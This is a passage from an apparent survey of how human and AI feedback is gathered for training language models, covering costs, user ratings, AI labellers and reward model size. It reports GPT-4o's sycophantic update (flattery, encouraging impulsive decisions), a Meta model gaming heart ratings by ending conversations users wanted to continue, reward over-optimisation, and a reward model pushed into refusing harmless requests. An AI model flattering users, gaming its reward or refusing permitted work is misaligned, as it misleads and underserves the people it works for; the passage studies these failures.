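One response is to prevent annotators from skipping the material. For *Timeline-Bench* (2026), 43 professional video editors compared 863 pairs of edited videos, with three editors judging each pair. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their answers. The answer buttons stayed locked until both videos had played to the end at normal speed, with sound, and the editors could not skip ahead on a first viewing. This method can't ensure that editors watch the videos while they play. It is also harder to apply to text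 because people read at different speeds, and the usual substitute is a minimum time. Feng and colleagues dropped 18 ratings that physicians had submitted in under ten seconds.

The other response is to check some of the labels and tie pay to the result. This is straightforward for image labelling, because a picture either shows a cat or it doesn't. Preferences have no correct answer to check against. Employers commonly compare the annotator's choices with an expert's, but two careful people often disagree, so a mismatch is weak evidence of careless work. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether each annotator is consistent, for example by giving them some pairs a second time.

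A simplified version of their model shows why this can work better. Suppose two careful people agree on 75% of pairs, a careful person always repeats their own choice, and careless labels are coin flips. An annotator who is always careful matches the expert 75% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of labels matches 70% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart with reasonable confidence takes more than 300 labels checked against the expert's. When pairs are repeated, the first annotator agrees with themselves every time and the second does so 82% of the time, so about 18 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

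Real annotators sometimes change their minds, as the ratings of the greeting show. If a careful annotator repeats a choice only 90% of the time, the number of repeats needed rises to about 36. A doctor who needs 20 minutes per comparison would spend about 12 hours on these repeats, whereas the expert check would take more than 100 hours of a second doctor's time.

Liu and colleagues then compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both fall short of what the buyer could achieve if effort were visible, but the shortfall shrinks as the buyer checks more labels. Checking four times as many labels cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under the steady scheme, but only to about half under the bonus. One possible reason is that a bonus gives people no reason to improve once they are safely over the threshold, or to try at all if they are far below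 it. The result is mathematical and assumes that annotators weigh pay against effort, so it leaves out people like Katya who enjoy doing the work well.

Showing annotators the same pair of answers twice and paying them to choose consistently doesn't ensure that they read the answers. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will earn the full reward without reading either one. Detecting this takes someone who has read both answers and knows the subject.

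## Feedback from the people who use a model

Someone who asks a chatbot a real question has a reason to read the answer, and knows better than any annotator what they wanted from it. A developer whose model has users therefore gets some judgements without paying for them, and the users may get a better model later. But users don't have to judge the answers, and they usually don't.

### What users leave, and how often

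The most explicit signal is a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Users also give implicit signals by what they do next, such as editing the answer, trying again or keeping suggested code. In a conversation, they may also comment on the answer in their next message.

People rarely rate a model's responses in everyday use. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which the study attributes to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

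The rate was much higher for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that users rated about 4.5% of its messages, and that 31% of users rated at least one. People trying out a chatbot are probably more willing to rate messages than people trying to fix a program.

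Accepted code is a useful signal in autocompletion, where a programmer either takes the suggested line or doesn't. Nam and colleagues point out that it works poorly in chat, because users often have nothing to accept. Retries are easier to observe. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations between people and various chatbots and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, and gave positive feedback in only nine.

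Estimates of how often users comment on a model's responses depend on what counts as a comment. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 found them in 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn. In the Google logs, an AI classifier found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

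Ratings and follow-up messages also give opposite impressions of how happy users are. About three quarters of the ratings of Anthropic's Claude in late 2024 were thumbs-up, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it classified 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Users may write more complaints than thanks because a complaint can get them a better answer.

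### How long 50,000 ratings take

If users rate one answer in 200, which is close to the rate at Google, collecting 50,000 ratings takes 10 million answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would collect them in under three hours. A small company whose model gives 10,000 answers a day would need 1,000 days, and would probably replace the model before then. The 372 Google developers would need about 43 years. Companies with heavily used models therefore get the most free ratings, and they are also the ones that can best afford to buy labels.

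A thumbs rating also judges only one answer, so 50,000 ratings are not equivalent to 50,000 comparisons. Comments arrive faster: if 8% of turns contain one, the small company would have 50,000 in about two months. But it would need another model to find them, and about seven in eight would be negative.

### Training on what users leave

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the language model Mixtral to search a million conversations for feedback. On conversations that people had already labelled, only 43% of what it flagged was correct. The team then fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently liked. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 69% of the time at 1.4 billion parameters, 81.5% at 2.8 billion and 77% at 7 billion.

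Most of that gain may have come from training on conversations of any kind, because the originals were base models that had not been trained to chat. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on liked answers. The team did not run this check on the two smaller models. Adding answers that users had disliked gained another one to three points, but only at 7 billion parameters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier evidence that preference training does not help smaller models.

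WildFeedback builds preference pairs from users' complaints. GPT-4 summarises what the dissatisfied user wanted and writes a new answer accordingly, and the original answer becomes the rejected one. Shi and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on these pairs with SFT and then DPO. Phi-3-mini's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test with an AI judge, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But it reached 32.5% with pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without any user feedback, so much of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4. In a second version, each model wrote both answers in its own pairs. Models trained on the pairs based on user feedback then scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than those trained on pairs without it, which is better evidence that the complaints helped.

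Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with both the larger model and the comparisons. Their method relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint once it has read it. For each token of the original answer, the training signal is

log π(token | conversation, user's next message) − log π(token | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. The training signal for those words is therefore negative, and training makes them less likely.

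The team trained the models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all five measures. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (from 37.9% to 46.1%), but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gained about a point each on AlpacaEval 2.

Other results are less encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' comments helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such results to the AI judges used in the tests. Without any training, they put real users' comments in the prompt and asked models to revise their answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fixed the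 problem 53% of the time with the comment and 26% without it. But when only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, a stronger AI judge preferred that revision 54% of the time. These rates are rough because another AI model judged whether a problem was fixed, and on real conversations it agreed with a human checker only slightly better than chance.

### A small model that learns every night

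Almost all of these models have more than 3 billion parameters. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, though with simulated users. The smaller model attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate judge accepted. When the judge had the correct answers, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Most of the gain came from learning to complete a purchase at all.

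Kongsilp then replaced this judge with a small model that read the users' reactions. It counted polite thanks as success, even when a user thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version accepted only about two attempts a day. It kept four of five runs at 53 to 60 points for two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause for the decline.

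In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking, so they sincerely thanked it for failures. Failures made up 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. When the model trained only on real successes, the rate still fell to 13%, so the misplaced thanks may explain only part of the drop.

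### The work that remains

Real users' ratings are free, but they need checking too. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of about 23,000 BlenderBot messages, for a total of about 69,000 judgements. The crowdworkers approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, but also of 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. Some users were trying to provoke the bot, and a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages in about a quarter of conversations. But the users may have been right in some of the disagreements, because the crowdworkers didn't know what each user had wanted and paid annotators are also inconsistent.

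A few bad labels can make a reward model much worse. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such complaints in a set of 186,000 labels, which they used to train reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The corrections raised the rate at which the smaller model preferred a correct refusal from 29% to 90%. However, the corrected model favored refusals too often. On harmless requests, the rate at which it preferred the helpful answer fell from 97% to 72%.

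Other feedback is correct but personal. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 paper, for example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. According to an AI check, only 48% of the comments they collected applied to everyone who might ask the same question. A wide mix of users helps average out such preferences. With training sets of equal size, Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the labels came from ten times as many people. A small deployment may not have that many users.

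The users who give ratings are also self-selected, as *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges about its Claude ratings. A rating is of little use without the conversation around it, which may be private. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones. For BlenderBot, Meta accepted only adults in the United States who had agreed to let it release their conversations. It asked them to leave out personal information, then removed identifying details itself. A small model has a privacy advantage because it can run and train on the user's own device, so the conversations need never leave it.

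Someone also has to build the tools for collecting users' feedback. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a plugin that lets people donate and rate their conversations with chatbots. Users could rate whole conversations in every chat interface the plugin supported, but individual answers in only one.

### Training a model to please

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

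OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy specifically. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so the decision to launch relied partly on the same kind of signal that had helped to train the model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

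The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated. An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating it. Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that differed only in how much weight this prediction was given alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

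The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, a rise from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Its helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, fell by 16%. With a third of that weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The most heavily weighted version had over-optimised against a reward model trained on real users' choices. Users had often added hearts to friendly goodbyes, so the model learned to say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and it sometimes tried to end conversations that users wanted to continue.

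### Volunteers

A developer without enough users can ask for volunteers. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that they produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, an average of about 12 messages and 34 ratings each. At the 17 cents a label that Bansal's team paid on Mechanical Turk, the ratings alone would have cost almost $80,000.

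The organisers declared the project complete later in 2023. Anyone can still train on the data, but nobody is adding ratings of newer models' answers to it.

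## Ways to need fewer human labels

A developer that can't buy or collect enough human judgements can have another model do most of the labelling, or get more out of each human judgement. Several recent methods do both.

### AI labels in place of human ones

In 2023 Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels by having PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies that people had already labelled. They took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its next word and averaged them over both orders of the two answers. A label could therefore be 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, which carries more information than a simple choice. Asking the model to write out its reasons first brought its labels closer to people's.

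The team then trained one small PaLM 2 model with the AI labels and another with the human labels, and had people judge the results:

| What people judged | Trained with AI labels | Trained with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The SFT model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. When people compared the model trained on AI labels directly with the one trained on human labels, they preferred the first 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, so neither kind of label had a clear advantage. Training on both kinds together did no better than training on human labels alone.

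PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the model it helped train, so some of the benefit could have come from its size. But when the labeller was the same size as the trained model, people still preferred the resulting summaries to those from the SFT model 68% of the time.

The AI labels still depended on human ones. Lee and colleagues chose the prompt for each task by checking which wording best reproduced people's choices on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. Those labels already existed, but a developer in a new field would have to buy new ones, which would cost $180,000 to $240,000 at the $60 per label from the earlier example with doctors.

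Later results are more mixed. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label dialogue and summary pairs from the same two public collections, and then trained models with DPO. On summaries, the model trained on AI labels beat the SFT model 59.2% of the time, nearly as often as the model trained on human labels (60.2%). On dialogue, the model trained on AI labels won 49.2% of the time, which is no improvement over the SFT model, while the model trained on human labels won 55.7%.

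One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues did little to tune the prompt, because a company that fine-tunes models for clients often can't look through the clients' data. They also used a different training method from Lee's team, and an AI judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) instead of people, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

AI labelling now works well where someone can write the standard down. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 Nano, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, marked answers as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. Its verdicts matched human labels on 91.9% of about 16,400 items in one dataset and 93.0% of about 11,700 in another. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.84 on the first dataset but only 0.77 on the second, which implies that guessing with the same mix of verdicts would already have matched the human labels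 on about 70% of the second dataset.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so no labeller could match 93% of individual preferences like theirs. It is more useful to know what kind of mistakes a labeller makes. Random slips by different annotators partly cancel out, but one model with one prompt tends to repeat the same mistake on similar pairs, and a reward model can learn that mistake as if it were a preference.

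### A labeller with 125 million parameters

A small model can also do the labelling. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They split 100,000 dialogue pairs from Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic in half. They trained OPT-125M on the human labels in one half, with SFT and then DPO. In the other half, they hid the human labels and used OPT-125M to label each pair instead, choosing the answer whose probability DPO had raised more. They then trained larger models on these new labels and compared them with models trained on the hidden human labels.

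A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. A trained model of 1.3 billion parameters averaged 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels. When Tao and Li repeated the experiment with five other random splits, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, which is better called a tie given the variation between runs. OPT-125M's labels also did at least as well as human labels for models of up to 13 billion parameters, even though they matched the human labels only 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

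This could suggest that the human labels were close to worthless. Tao and Li's control experiments help to test that. The table gives the scores of the 1.3-billion-parameter model after training on different labels:

| Labels used in training | Match with human labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | – | 2.2 |
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels, with 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
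| Only the randomly reversed pairs | 0% | 1.53 |
| Only the pairs where OPT-125M disagreed with people, labelled its way | 0% | 4.01 |

The human labels carried information, because training on reversed ones left the model worse than no training. Reversing 39.4% of the labels at random also lowered the model's score by about 0.7 points. OPT-125M's labels differed from the human ones just as often but didn't lower the score, because they differed mostly on pairs of about equal quality, where it matters little which answer the model learns from. On the pairs where the labels differed, the scoring model gave an average of 5.17 to OPT-125M's choices and 5.53 to the annotators'.

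OPT-125M had also learned from about 50,000 human labels. In effect it averaged them, which removed some of the individual annotators' errors. Tao and Li then cut the human-labelled share to a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,250 pairs, and the result was still close to that of human labels. GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on the human labels, was a worse labeller than OPT-125M. So in this experiment several thousand human labels helped a lot, and the tens of thousands after them added very little.

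Even that conclusion is provisional, because no people judged the finished models. In one pair, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The annotator preferred a reply that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M chose one that named kale and broccoli. The scoring model gave the direct answer 6.82 and the question 3.25. If reward models generally favour direct answers, then OPT-125M and the scoring model share a bias, and higher scores may partly reflect that bias rather than better answers. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 compare answers, and it chose each kind of model about half the time, but 100 prompts are too few to detect a difference of several points.

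### Sending only some pairs to people

If a cheap labeller gets the easy pairs right, a developer can save people's time for the hard ones. But it is difficult to tell which pairs are hard before anyone has labelled them.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes how a team at the Allen Institute for AI trained a small statistical model to decide which pairs of answers people should label and which GPT-4 should label. The team started with more than 10,000 pairs that had labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4. It trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels and scored them on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. It then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs that people labeled, such as how many had long prompts or very similar answers. The regression can rate thousands of mixtures without training a reward model on each, and the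 team used the mixture with the highest predicted score.

The reward model trained with about 37% human labels did better on RewardBench than one trained entirely on human labels. The same approach worked on three other datasets. For the 50,000 everyday comparisons in the earlier illustration, using human labels for only 37% would cut wages from $208,000 to about $77,000. But the team needed both human and AI labels for its entire first dataset to fit the regression, so a developer saves money only if that regression still holds for the developer's own data.

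The regression also showed that human labels helped most when the prompt raised a moderate safety concern or the request was moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple pairs don't need a human label and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. Sending people the most complex pairs may therefore waste their time.

Xu and colleagues' method, RLTHF, needs far fewer human labels and no regression. It works as follows:

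1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the answer labelled better above the one labelled worse. Labels near the top fit the general pattern. Labels near the bottom fit it badly, often because GPT-4o chose wrongly.
3. At the very bottom, where the scores strongly contradict the labels, the method reverses the labels without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above those.
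4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the labels near the top. The method leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between, and the cycle starts again.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset for several rounds, then used the last reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of the full dialogue dataset and 7% of the summary dataset. Agreement with human labels on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. The model trained on the resulting dialogue data beat the SFT model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when people labelled all the pairs and 52.5% when they labelled only as many as in this method, chosen at random.

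The repetition and the omission of doubtful pairs were essential. In a separate test on dialogue, accuracy stayed at about 76% after five rounds with no human labels. It also stayed at about 76% with human labels but without those two steps, and rose to 88% with human labels and both steps. A few thousand human corrections have little effect on a reward model that is also training on many more uncorrected mistakes.

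At the everyday rate, human labels for 6% of 50,000 pairs would cost about $12,500, and AI labels for the whole set would add about $3,000. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because the method leaves the difficult pairs to people. If those pairs take twice as long to judge, the human labels would cost about $25,000.

The "human" labels in this experiment came from the existing datasets and were revealed as needed. An accuracy of almost 90% is well above the rate at which people usually agree about dialogue, which suggests that the test labels were cleaner than those a developer would get from a vendor. The method looks for labels that don't fit the pattern, so it should work best when the human labels follow a pattern closely.

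### Choosing the most informative pairs

RLTHF searches existing labels for mistakes, whereas active learning, an older idea from statistics, chooses which examples to label by how much the model would learn from their labels. Liu, Shi and Sun count active learning among the statistical questions RLHF raises, because each human comparison is in effect a small experiment the developer pays for.

Among pairs of answers that a reward model is unsure about, a developer learns more by labeling those on which separately trained models disagree. Suppose a developer trains two reward models on the same labels from different random starts. For one pair, one model predicts a 90% chance that people prefer answer A, and the other predicts 10%. For another pair, both predict 50%. The average prediction is 50% in each case. A label on the first pair gives strong evidence about which model is right, about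 0.53 bits of information on average. A label on the second pair gives no such evidence, because both models made the same prediction. People may be divided about that pair, and paying for more labels would only confirm that.

The largest savings come from a classification task. Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, published in August 2025, describes how the company cut a training set from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500, while the model's agreement with human experts rose by up to 65%. joejoe1313 (2025), a blogger who summarised the work under the same title, explains the steps. A language model first sorts a large pool of examples into two classes, using only instructions or a few examples. A clustering program then groups similar examples to find where the two classes overlap, and experts label examples from those areas. The team fine-tunes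 the model on these labels and repeats the process, for five or six rounds in all. The original labels came from crowdworkers, and 250 to 450 expert labels replaced them.

The experts sorted single examples into categories, and the training involved no comparisons, reward model or policy, so this is not RLHF. The improvement is in Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, so a 65% gain could mean a rise from 0.30 to about 0.50.

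The experiment also changed two things at once, by using expert labellers and by choosing the examples better. It tested for agreement with experts, which would favour expert labels even if the team had chosen the examples at random. Fewer labels also don't necessarily cost less. At the 17 cents per label that Bansal's team paid, 100,000 crowd labels would cost $17,000, while 250 to 450 labels at the doctors' rate of $60 each would cost $15,000 to $27,000.

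The gains of 55% to 65% were for the larger of Google's two Gemini Nano models for phones, which has 3.25 billion parameters. They do not show that the smaller model gained as much, and a small model may be less able to learn a subtle boundary from a few hundred examples.

Choosing examples carefully doesn't always help. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared three ways to pick which answers an expert would critique in writing: choosing at random, choosing those on which the grading model's own scores varied most, and choosing those on which it differed most from the expert. None produced a better grader than the others. There were about 100 answers to choose from, and the grader's instructions could fit only five to ten critiques, so careful selection could not have helped much.

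### Asking for a critique instead of a choice

A person spends minutes reading to make one comparison, which gives at most one bit of information and doesn't explain the choice. Ye and Benton's main experiments test whether written criticism can make up for fewer judgements.

The study trained two models. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, wrote plans for experiments in AI safety research. The "expert" was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of an answer and then scored the answer out of 100. No person gave feedback during training.

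As a benchmark, Ye and Benton had the expert score every answer during reinforcement learning. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They call this rise the performance gap, and judge other methods by the share of it recovered. They then replaced the expert with a proxy, a copy of the model being trained. Without the expert's critiques, the proxy recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans before over-optimisation set in.

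Ye and Benton improved the proxy in a repeated loop. The expert critiques some of the current policy's answers, and a strong model turns the critiques into a marking guide for the proxy. The policy trains against the proxy's scores for 50 steps, and then the expert grades 100 fresh answers. Training continues unless the expert's scores have clearly fallen, which means the policy has over-optimised against the proxy. In that case, training stops and the loop restarts with new critiques and a new guide. Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

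This loop recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements than the benchmark. Most of those judgements were used to check for over-optimisation and to choose between marking guides. Nearly all of the gain came before the second rewrite of the guide. The loop also recovered about 35% of the gap for plans, no better than the proxy did without critiques.

Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better. The proxy learns to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores, and gets a new batch of them at fixed intervals instead of when over-optimisation appears. Qwen3-8B recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with three times fewer. Haiku 4.5 recovered all of it with 10 times fewer.

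The benefit came from the written part of the feedback. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy for the stories on the expert's scores alone, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps every time, even with as many judgements as the most expensive version had used. Training on the critiques without the scores worked as well as training on both. The proxy could learn to predict a score of 62 from a story's length or vocabulary, whereas a critique that mentions a clichéd ending identifies a specific flaw that the proxy can learn to detect in new stories.

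The critiques also had to cover answers from later in training. When Ye and Benton restarted the policy from the beginning, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. Critiques therefore reduce the number of judgements a developer needs, but the developer still needs on-policy data.

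The saving would be smaller with human experts, because writing a page of criticism takes longer than giving a score. If a critique takes 20 minutes and a score takes five, a twentieth as many judgements would still take a fifth of the work. The saving is also measured against an expert who scores every answer during training, which no developer would ask people to do. Even the fine-tuned version that used the fewest critiques needed 3,000 before reinforcement learning began and 1,500 more at each update. At 20 minutes each, the first 3,000 would take 1,000 hours and cost $180,000 at the doctors' rate. A much smaller batch might do harm, because fine-tuning on too few critiques made the story proxy agree with the expert less than it had before.

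People's ratings are also less consistent than those of Claude Opus, the AI expert. Its scores for the same story varied by only four or five points, far less than one person's ratings of the same greeting in PRISM. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified substitute for a human expert, and they ran each method only once or twice. Their method also requires the proxy to follow a long critique and apply it to a different text. An 8-billion-parameter model could do that after several thousand examples, but a 1-billion-parameter model may need more or fail to learn it.

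## How well small and large reward models learn human preferences

In RLHF, the policy learns what people want only through the reward model, so the reward model is the first place where size could matter. Reward models are usually tested on comparisons they were not trained on, and accuracy is how often they give the higher score to the answer that people chose. Guessing gets 50%, and no model can get 100% on everyday questions because people disagree about which answer is better.

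### Accuracy by size

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared Anthropic models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One dataset had 64,000 training pairs of summaries ranked by human workers. The team trained some models to imitate the better summary in each pair, and trained others on both summaries as reward models. To test an imitation model, they took its choice between two new summaries to be the one it gave the higher probability. The reward models were far more accurate. Across several tasks where quality is a matter of degree, their lead over imitation also tended to grow with model size. They had almost no lead on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether code passes its tests.

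The team also tried to save on labels by training first on preferences that people had already expressed online about text other people wrote, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and the reversal of vandalism on Wikipedia. After millions of these pairs, each model trained on only 500 pairs for its target task. The extra step clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones, though the team tested no sizes between 810 million and 2.7 billion. With 5,000 pairs it still helped the large models, but less. These results are averages over seven tests, and only the one on summaries involved people comparing a model's outputs. The others covered common sense and ethics, so the 1 billion threshold is weak evidence about human feedback in particular.

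Small reward models have improved greatly since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained on 26 million pairs from public datasets. Annotators checked and labelled only a small share of the pairs by hand. Language models labelled more, using similar pairs from the annotators as examples, and reward models trained on all these labels helped to filter the rest.

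The table gives the accuracy of five of these models and of the best earlier open one, INF-ORM. The average covers seven tests, and the other columns come from individual tests:

| Reward model | Average | Real people's choices | Style favours the worse answer | Several equally good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
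| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 | 54.0 | 86.2 |

Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family adds only about 5 points on predicting real people's choices. Switching from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters adds nearly 7. The smallest model does slightly better than the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Size matters much more when the worse answer has the more attractive style, and when a prompt has several equally good answers that should get similar scores.

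Human work still mattered in this project. In an early round, cleaning the labels raised the average by 2.3 points when people did it, but by only 0.1 when language models did it without human examples. Annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 when they also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants.

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, tested reward models with only 150 million and 400 million parameters. Three 400-million-parameter models, one each for chat, reasoning and safety, averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter model. They matched the larger model on reasoning (91.2% to 90.6%) but were well behind on chat (78.8% to 89.7%), the part closest to everyday preferences. Specialists with 150 million parameters averaged 78.4%, and a single 400-million-parameter model trained on all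 three subjects scored only 75.6%.

Pan's models read both answers together, while the standard test has the reward model score each answer separately, so the results are not directly comparable. Because of this design, Pan's models can pick the better answer in a pair for DPO, but they don't give a single answer the score that PPO needs.

### Training a policy against the score

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show how soon over-optimisation will set in. Measuring that with people is expensive because it takes many judgements at many points during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a model. Their "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, which had learned from human labels, and they treated its scores as the truth.

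The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better, so all the labels are AI feedback and contain no random errors. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used PPO to train a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

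The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from its starting point. With the starting policy's score set to zero, this formula fitted the gold score R well:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. The formula breaks down very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

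Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for all sizes of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. So a small reward model is about as useful as a large one early in training, and then it fails sooner. The following example uses invented values, with α = 1 for both proxies, β = 0.5 for the smaller one and β = 0.4 for the larger one:

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Gold score, smaller proxy | Gold score, larger proxy |
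|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
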